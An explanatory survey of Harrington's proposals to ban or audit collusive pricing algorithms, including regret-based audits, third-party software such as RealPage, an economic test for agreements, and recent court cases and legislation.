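Harrington developed the proposal in a *Science* article with the four economists who ran the best-known Q-learning experiments (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). They suggest using the forced price cut from those experiments as an audit. They also suggest looking for price matching, in which one firm changes its price and the other follows, and for stronger reactions to price cuts than to price increases, which are usual among colluding firms. Since programs may also invent strategies that no economist has thought of, the article proposes adding a module that explains a program's strategy in words, as pricing agents built on language models already do.

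Calvano and colleagues cite as a precedent the 2017 case of Michael Coscia, in which a US court treated certain programmed trading rules as illegal. The precedent is weaker than it looks because Coscia had programs place orders that he meant to cancel, and Congress had passed a law against placing orders with that intention. Harrington's booksellers intended only to raise their profits. The article also suggests making firms legally responsible for whatever pricing rules their programs learn, which fits the booksellers' case better because it does not depend on what they intended.

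### Whether a ban would spare useful algorithms

A per se rule makes sense only if it seldom prohibits valuable conduct. Harrington lists four ways pricing software can make a firm more efficient: it can estimate demand, find the best price for current conditions, change prices quickly, and tailor prices to individual customers. None of these requires the firm to influence its competitors' future prices, which is the purpose of a reward–punishment scheme. Some even hinder collusion, because price experiments disturb a stable high price and competitors find it hard to monitor prices that vary by customer.

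Harrington calls this a first cut, and its treatment of speed looks most doubtful. A program that responds to competitors within minutes can follow the market closely, but it can also punish undercutting just as quickly. Calvano and colleagues point out that faster punishment reduces the gain from undercutting, and they cite the easy availability of competitors' prices online as one reason to worry about algorithmic collusion.

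The premise may hold in a narrower form. A law could forbid price cuts that make sense only because of their effect on competitors' later prices. A firm that matches a competitor's 5 percent price cut may want to keep its customers, but if it cuts by 20 percent and loses money doing so, it is probably trying to deter the competitor from further cuts. An expert would need good estimates of demand and cost to identify such responses, and some punishments would still escape the prohibition. In Harrington's example, the low price is always the most profitable immediate response, so the firm does not sacrifice any profit that an expert could detect when it punishes a competitor.

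Harrington accepts that if the properties that help collusion turn out to overlap heavily with those that help efficiency, a ban would either catch very little or discourage competition.

### High prices without punishment

Even a perfect test for punishment would miss some high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers who choose their algorithms in turn. The first uses a "no-regret" learning algorithm, which in the long run earns at least about as much as any single fixed price would have. Prices can end up high even if the second seller's algorithm ignores its competitor and draws prices at random from a fixed distribution.

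An invented example shows how this raises prices. Customers will pay up to $10, neither firm has any costs, prices are in whole dollars, and everyone buys from the cheaper firm. Firm II tosses a coin every day to decide whether to charge $10 or $5. Firm I's program learns that a price of $9 wins the customers on half the days and earns $4.50 a day on average, while $4 wins them every day but earns only $4, so it charges $9. Firm II sells only on the days when it charges $5, so it earns $2.50 a day on average. Customers pay an average of $7, although competition would bring the price down to about $1.

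An investigator who tested firm II's program would find that it does not react to anything. Firm I's program does react, but only as a competitor should. If firm II settled on $8, firm I's program would learn to charge $7. The risk of losing customers discourages firm II from switching to $8, but a law that banned firm I's response would ban undercutting.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that both firms earn a substantial share of monopoly revenue in a broad class of such cases. In their numerical results, the firms' total share is about 74 percent or more. In some cases neither firm could gain by switching to another algorithm, so the high prices do not come from a failure to optimise. The researchers conclude that economists, including Harrington, may have to stop treating threats as a precondition for collusion.

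This result is compatible with Harrington's definition of collusion, since he always accepted that high prices can have other causes. It is a bigger problem for his remedy, because a ban on punishment would leave these customers paying $7. It is unknown how many real firms price like firm II, and the proofs concern two sellers facing a fixed total demand. Prices do become competitive when both sellers use common no-regret programs in the simplest version of the market.

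Differences in how often firms change their prices can also raise prices without collusion. A shop that changes its prices once a week knows that a competitor whose software updates prices hourly will undercut whatever it posts. A deep price cut would win the shop few customers, so it posts a higher price, and the competitor charges slightly less. Both charge more than they would if they had equally fast software, and neither gives up profit now for a reward later.

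Regulators could make every seller change prices on the same schedule, perhaps once a day. This would be easy to enforce, but firms would respond more slowly to changes in demand, and setting prices at the same time might help them collude. Regulators could instead stop programs from using competitors' prices. This would apply Harrington's rule for the two-price market to real markets, but someone would have to inspect every program to enforce it.

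### Auditing the results

Hartline and colleagues audit how well a firm priced instead of searching for punishment. They measure the firm's calibrated regret. For each price the firm charged, the auditor calculates how much more it would have earned by charging the best alternative on those occasions. If no alternative would have earned much more, the firm was responding competitively to its market.

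In Harrington's two-price market, a firm that always prices high alongside its competitor earns 4 per period but would have earned 6 by undercutting, so its regret is 2 per period. The calculation holds the competitor's prices fixed and leaves out the retaliation that undercutting would have provoked, so it can reveal collusion without anyone identifying the threat of retaliation. It also detects the firm that tosses a coin, which earned an average of $2.50 a day but could have earned $8 by always charging $8 while its competitor charged $9.

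The auditor needs a log of the program's prices, its sales, and the probability with which it chose each price. The small random variations in price help the auditor estimate what other prices would have earned. A firm can pass the audit regardless of what its competitors do, so it can check its own compliance, which Kühn argued would be difficult under Harrington's test.

The main difficulty is that the auditor may know a firm's cost only roughly. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which two firms with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 if they competed, and 0.60 and 0.66 if they colluded. But with the same demand, a firm whose cost is about 0.26 would also charge 0.60 as its best response to a price of 0.66. An auditor who cannot rule out a cost of 0.26 therefore has to let the first firm pass.

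In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) found that Q-learning programs that had learned supracompetitive prices failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but passed when the auditor allowed for much higher costs. The paper therefore proposes keeping the audit as a per se rule but adding a case-by-case inquiry into which costs are reasonable. It also drops the original audit's awkward requirement that a program occasionally charge every possible price, and instead assumes the worst about prices the program never tries.

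A firm can also fail an audit of results for an innocent reason, such as its program never having learned to undercut rivals. The 2024 article argues that this does little harm, because a good program can pass with minor changes. That is a reasonable argument for making the audit a condition of using pricing software, but a less persuasive one for treating a firm with a poor program as a price-fixer.

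### The legal route and the response of authorities

Harrington relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act rather than the Sherman Act because autonomous programs make no agreement. Section 5 forbids "unfair methods of competition" and does not require an agreement. In cartel cases, the FTC had mostly used it against firms that invited a competitor to collude when there was no proof that the competitor accepted. Harrington thought the agency could extend Section 5 to collusive algorithms and that its work on privacy and data security had given it some of the necessary expertise.

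The FTC's 2015 enforcement principles fitted this plan, except that they called for weighing a practice's harm against its benefits, while Harrington wanted a per se ban. He was willing to accept such weighing if research showed that collusive algorithms also had real benefits. The agency withdrew the principles in 2021, and the policy statement that replaced them in 2022 moved away from this weighing.

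Courts may be harder to satisfy than the agency. In 1984 a federal appeals court rejected an FTC case against makers of petrol additives whose practices had made it easier to match prices without an agreement. The court wanted evidence of either an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason. Harrington's booksellers had no such purpose, so the FTC would have to show that their algorithms' collusive properties served no legitimate use. Sethi's 2026 proposal to cover these algorithms under the Sherman Act would avoid Section 5, but it would also require experts who can tell a collusive algorithm from a useful one.

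The FTC hearing is the clearest case of an authority examining Harrington's proposal. Other official work on algorithmic collusion was separate from his proposal. The OECD held a roundtable on algorithms and collusion in June 2017, before his article appeared, and the article cites its papers. Maurice Stucke, a law professor on the FTC panel, reported that the French and German authorities had announced research projects, and that Germany's Monopolies Commission had recommended systematic investigations of markets at risk. Stucke did not connect these plans with Harrington's proposed ban.

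In 2020, the European Commission considered a new power to intervene in markets prone to tacit collusion, but the law that followed, the Digital Markets Act, regulates large platforms instead. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat an algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it. This resembles the suggestion in *Science* to make firms responsible for their programs, but European law still requires some form of coordination between the firms.

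No jurisdiction appears to have adopted Harrington's ban. In late 2025, the American Antitrust Institute, a US advocacy group, still saw no consensus on whether existing antitrust law could deal with autonomous collusion. San Francisco's 2024 ban on rent-setting software is a per se rule, as Hartline and colleagues note, but enforcing it doesn't require finding a reward–punishment scheme. The city was responding to landlords' use of the same company's software.

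## When competitors use the same company's pricing algorithm

The best-known seller of rent-setting software is RealPage, a Texas company that recommends rents to competing landlords. Third parties like RealPage collect their clients' data, train a pricing algorithm on that data, and charge a fee for recommended prices, which each client can accept or reject. They usually have more data and expertise than a client could afford alone. But competition depends on firms setting prices independently, and these clients all take advice from the same company.

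Harrington distinguishes three ways in which this can harm customers:

- **A price-fixing agreement.** Competitors agree, with the third party's help, to adopt its algorithm or follow its recommendations. This is a hub-and-spoke cartel, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers it.
- **An agreement to exchange information.** Competitors agree to pool their data through the third party, and the exchange weakens competition even if nobody agrees on prices.
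- **Harm the third party causes on its own.** It raises prices through the algorithm's design, without its clients requesting, approving or even knowing about it.

If the third party acts alone, a court will find no agreement among competitors, just as with the booksellers' autonomous programs. It therefore matters whether a third party would want to raise prices if nobody asked it to.

### What the seller gains

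Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, found that collusion does not necessarily make a pricing algorithm more attractive to buyers. What a firm will pay depends on how much more profit it earns with the algorithm than without it, and if the algorithm makes competitors charge more, a firm without it profits too. Germany's Monopolies Commission had overlooked this when it warned that a seller might regard collusion as an advantage that attracts buyers.

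In his model, a third party designs an algorithm and sets a fee, and two competing firms decide whether to buy it. Demand varies over time or between groups of customers, and only the algorithm can track these changes. A firm without the algorithm has to charge one price, which it sets as the best response to its competitor's average price.

Suppose each firm sells a − 2p + P units, where p is its own price and P is its competitor's, and each unit costs the firm 1. The level of demand, a, is 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Harrington's formulas give the results below. Profit and customers' surplus are both per firm. Profit is before any fee, and surplus is what customers would have been willing to pay beyond the price.

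| How the firms set prices | Price in weak demand | Price in strong demand | Average price | Profit | Customers' surplus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One price throughout | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 18.00 | 20.00 |
| Each firm designs its own algorithm | 3.33 | 4.67 | 4.00 | 18.89 | 18.89 |
| Third party maximises its fee | 3.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 19.00 | 18.50 |
| Third party maximises joint profit | 4.50 | 6.50 | 5.50 | 21.25 | 10.63 |

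A third party could not sell an algorithm that maximises joint profit. A firm whose competitor used it would earn 22.78 by not adopting it and charging 4.38, but only 21.25 by adopting it. If the average price stays at 4, a firm earns 19 by adopting the algorithm and 18 by not adopting it, so the third party can charge a fee of 1.

The third party's algorithm raises its clients' profit by making prices respond more strongly to demand than the firms' own algorithms would. A firm that doesn't use it cannot exploit it, because that firm's profit depends only on its competitor's average price. Customers who buy when demand is weak pay less, but customers as a group lose. Most of their loss comes from prices varying with demand at all, and outsourcing adds the last 0.39. The firms don't gain either, since the third party's fee takes their extra profit. Harrington finds that outsourcing does more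 harm when the firms' products are more alike, because competition would then make the firms' own algorithms respond less to demand, while the third party's algorithm responds as strongly as before.

These results depend on two restrictions that Harrington imposes for legal reasons: the fee cannot depend on the clients' profits, and the algorithm cannot respond to whether a competitor has also bought it. A third party with a share of the profits would want the monopoly price. If its algorithm could detect other clients, it could charge the monopoly price only when both firms had bought it, which would make not buying unattractive. The results also differ when demand hardly varies. The third party then sells to one firm, which commits to a somewhat higher price, and the competitor raises its price by less.

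In *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition*, Harrington (2020) had instead concluded that outsourcing raises average prices even if only one firm uses the algorithm. In that draft, the third party maximised its users' profit, and chance decided which firms became users, so high prices could not discourage firms from adopting the algorithm. He expected the result to hold when firms chose for themselves, because both would want to adopt. Both do adopt in the 2022 model when demand varies enough, but the third party has to make adopting more profitable than not adopting, and this removes the increase in the average price. Harrington also suggested in the draft that each third party be limited to one client per market. In the 2022 article, he leaves the effects of such a limit to future research.

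Both versions assume that clients charge whatever the algorithm recommends, but RealPage's clients often did not. According to the Justice Department's complaint, landlords set rents within 1 percent of the recommendation only 40 to 50 percent of the time, although more than 85 percent of rents were within 5 percent of it.

Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party’s Pricing Algorithm*, therefore let firms reject recommendations. In the example, a client would earn more by charging 4.75 when told to charge 5 in strong demand, and 3.25 when told to charge 3 in weak demand. The third party prevents this by refusing future service to any client that deviates. The average price remains at 4. If firms care only about current profit, the third party can do no better than the algorithm the firms would have designed themselves. Prices come closer to 3 and 5 as firms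 give more weight to the future.

A third party may therefore drop clients who ignore its advice even when nobody is colluding, so a court should be careful about treating this as evidence of a cartel. But the model does not explain RealPage's acceptance rates, because it assumes that firms accept every recommendation. Harrington and Ortner call this a gap in the theory.

### A test for an agreement

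If competitors agree to adopt together, the third party no longer has to persuade each of them separately, so it can maximise their joint profit as a cartel manager would. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington 2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025) bases a test on this difference. The average price of adopters rises with the adoption rate, the share of competitors using the algorithm, if firms have an agreement but not if they adopt independently.

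An example with many firms shows why. Each firm sells 10 − 2p + P units on average, where P is now the average price of its rivals. The unit cost is still 1.

| Adoption rate | Adopters' average price, independent adoption | Adopters' average price, agreement | Non-adopters' price, agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half | 4.00 | 4.51 | 4.07 |
| All | 4.00 | 5.50 | – |

A firm that raises its price by 1 on its own loses 2 units of sales. If half the firms raise their prices by 1 together, each loses only 1.5, because half of its rivals have raised their prices too. The colluding adopters' best price is then (11.5 + 0.5q)/3, where q is the outsiders' price, and the outsiders' best price is (12 + 0.5p)/3.5, where p is the adopters' price. Solving the two equations gives 4.51 for adopters and 4.07 for outsiders. If every firm adopts, each sells 10 − p units, and its profit, (p − 1)(10 − p),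 is highest at a price of 5.50.

The calculation assumes that the parties to the agreement either all adopt or all stay out, so it leaves out each firm's incentive to stay out while the others collude. Leaving aside the benefit of tracking demand, when half the firms adopt, an outsider earns 18.89 and an adopter earns 18.50. When all adopt, a firm that left would earn 22.78 instead of 20.25.

To run this test, an investigator needs to know which firms adopted the algorithm and when, what they charged, and what else affected their prices. The adoption rate also has to vary across markets or over time. Harrington prefers this test to simply comparing adopters with non-adopters, because adopters may have lower costs, which would hide a collusive markup. He regards the German petrol study as a proof of concept.

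Several things could mislead the investigator:

- **Unusual demand.** Independent adopters' prices respond more strongly to demand as the adoption rate rises. If the data cover only periods when demand is 12, their price rises from 4.67 at half adoption to 5.00 at full adoption, although nobody is colluding. Harrington therefore asks for data that represent the full range of demand.
- **Differences in cost.** If high-cost firms adopt first, the average price may fall as others join, which would hide an agreement. If low-cost firms adopt first, it may rise without one.
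- **Collusion by non-adopters.** If every firm in the market belongs to the cartel, including those without the algorithm, prices will be at the monopoly level whatever the adoption rate.

Harrington derived the test for markets with linear demand and similar firms. He argues that the incentives behind it apply more generally, but he has not proved this for every kind of market.

A harder problem is that the test may detect a collusive design without showing who agreed to it. The independent case assumes that the third party's fee does not depend on its clients' profits. If the fee did, the third party might maximise their joint profit without being asked, and prices would then rise with adoption even though the clients had agreed to nothing. Investigators should therefore check the fee contract before inferring a conspiracy from the prices.

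Harrington proposes using the test as circumstantial evidence, alongside evidence of communication. It could be most useful early in a lawsuit, when US plaintiffs must show that an agreement is plausible before they can demand internal documents. Once plaintiffs have access to the algorithm, an expert could test it directly by varying the adoption rate and checking whether its prices rise in most states of demand.

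Harrington wrote in his January 2024 draft that no party in the litigation over these algorithms had retained him. In the July 2024 version, he disclosed that a defendant in the hotel litigation had since retained him, and that no client had funded the study or had a right to review it. His finding that independent adoption leaves average prices unchanged is useful to such a defendant, but he had already published it for the two-firm case in 2022, before the hotel lawsuits began. The test could also hurt a defendant whose prices fail it.

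### Why a better algorithm makes a better hub

A hub has to help competitors settle on prices, check that they charge those prices, and punish any that don't. Harrington argues that a data analytics company can do all three better than a manufacturer that coordinates its retailers. The analytics company can adjust the collusive price to demand, it receives its clients' actual prices, and it can cut off a client that cheats.

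He also finds that collusion becomes more profitable as the third party's legitimate service becomes more valuable. A firm that leaves the cartel can undercut it but loses the ability to track demand. When that ability is worth more, the third party can set a higher markup before firms leave.

In the example, if all firms adopt the algorithm and charge an average price of p, a firm that leaves gains 1.125 × (p − 4)² by undercutting the others but loses the value of tracking demand, which is a quarter of the variance of demand. If demand alternates between 9 and 11, its variance is 1, and the cartel can hold an average price of up to 4.47 even if every firm is free to leave and the algorithm costs nothing. If demand alternates between 7 and 13, the variance is 9 and the limit rises to 5.41.

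Enforcement is harder when the third party sells a useful product. If the product were useless, the seller would be suspicious, because its clients must be paying for something else. An excellent product gives the seller an innocent explanation for its success, but also the best opportunity to run a cartel. The seller's conversations with clients are also harder to interpret, because a pricing consultant is paid to discuss prices, while a manufacturer that discusses retail prices with competing shops looks suspicious.

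Plaintiffs in the apartment and equipment rental cases have argued that no firm would hand its confidential data to a third party unless it expected its competitors to do the same. Courts treat conduct as evidence of an agreement if it makes sense only as part of a joint plan. Harrington replies that sharing data with a third party can make sense without a joint plan. The recommended prices reveal almost nothing about competitors' data, and a firm can gain from better pricing even if it is the only client.

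His reply is persuasive when a client is mainly buying expertise, but weaker when it is mainly buying information drawn from its competitors' current data, because the service is then worth much less if they do not contribute. Harrington and Ortner suggest that this could help explain RealPage's dominance, since a third party with more clients would know more about demand. The complaint quotes a sales pitch in which RealPage claimed 80 to 85 percent of the market. Even if clients chose RealPage for this reason, that would not prove a conspiracy, because people can join a popular network without agreeing to join together.

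Recent models also differ on how much of the pooled information a third party should pass on. In Harrington and Ortner's model, the third party recommends a different price for each level of demand, so clients can infer how strong demand is. Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky, whose 2025 model of collusion they discuss, find that a third party does better by recommending the same price for a range of strong demand states, because clients then cannot tell when undercutting would be most profitable. Harrington's test measures only how prices change with adoption, so it would not detect this concealment, although an audit of the algorithm could. The two models make different assumptions about how demand varies, so recommending the same price across strong demand states does not prove collusion.

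### Rents, hotel rooms and new laws

Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied the effects of pricing software on US apartment rents. According to their 2023 abstract, which Harrington quotes, buildings with the software raised rents more in booms and lowered them more in busts than other buildings in the same market. Where more buildings used it, rents were higher for adopters and non-adopters alike. Harrington's models predict the stronger response to demand with or without an agreement. If the researchers have fully accounted for differences in demand, the rise in rents with adoption fits the models only if there was an agreement. The study is evidence of harm, but it cannot rule out that the software company caused it on its own.

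The apartment cases have gone further in court than the hotel cases. Harrington reported in January 2026 that private claims over apartment rents had survived motions to dismiss. In its own case against RealPage, the Justice Department accused the company and several landlords of unlawfully agreeing to share information. In November 2025 the department and RealPage proposed a settlement that would stop the software from using competitors' non-public data to set current rents and let it train on such data only if they were at least a year old.

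In the Las Vegas hotel case, a judge found that even if a third party used all its customers' data to improve its product, this did not suggest that one hotel could see another's confidential information. The judge dismissed the case in 2024, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2025. By then the plaintiffs had dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with each other, so the appeals court decided only whether each hotel's separate licence for the software restrained trade.

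In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* (2025), Harrington concludes that existing law is inadequate, partly because a third party may have an incentive to recommend supracompetitive prices without its clients' support or knowledge. This seems to conflict with his models, in which a third party acting alone leaves the average price at the competitive level, but the two are compatible if real third parties are not bound by the models' restrictions on fees and design. In December 2025, he and the law professor Samuel Weinstein addressed this kind of harm in a working paper, *A Remedy for Third-Party Pricing Algorithms*.

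The 2025 article also argues that recently proposed remedies neglect the algorithms' efficiencies and may not prevent the harm. The 2022 model offers only limited support for the efficiency point. In the example, varying prices with demand raises firms' profits by less than it costs customers, so a ban would leave customers better off. Harrington notes that such results can change with the shape of demand, and a better algorithm may have other benefits, such as filling apartments that would otherwise be empty.

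California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, stays closest to existing law. It prohibits using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and makes it easier for plaintiffs to get past a motion to dismiss. It also prohibits coercing another business into adopting a recommended price, even if there is no agreement among competitors. A threat to cut off clients who reject recommendations might count as coercion. In Harrington and Ortner's model, third parties make that threat even when the average price is competitive.

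New York's law on rents, which took effect in December 2025, goes further and prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that combines data from several owners. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the landlords communicated with each other, so the law can cover harm that a software company causes alone. It also prohibits software that merely helps landlords respond to demand.

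The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, remains a proposal. It would ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' non-public data, in any industry, and would presume an agreement in some cases where competitors share an algorithm. The ban would directly address harmful exchanges of information but would do less against a hub-and-spoke cartel, because a third party that can estimate demand from public data could still set prices to maximise its clients' joint profit.
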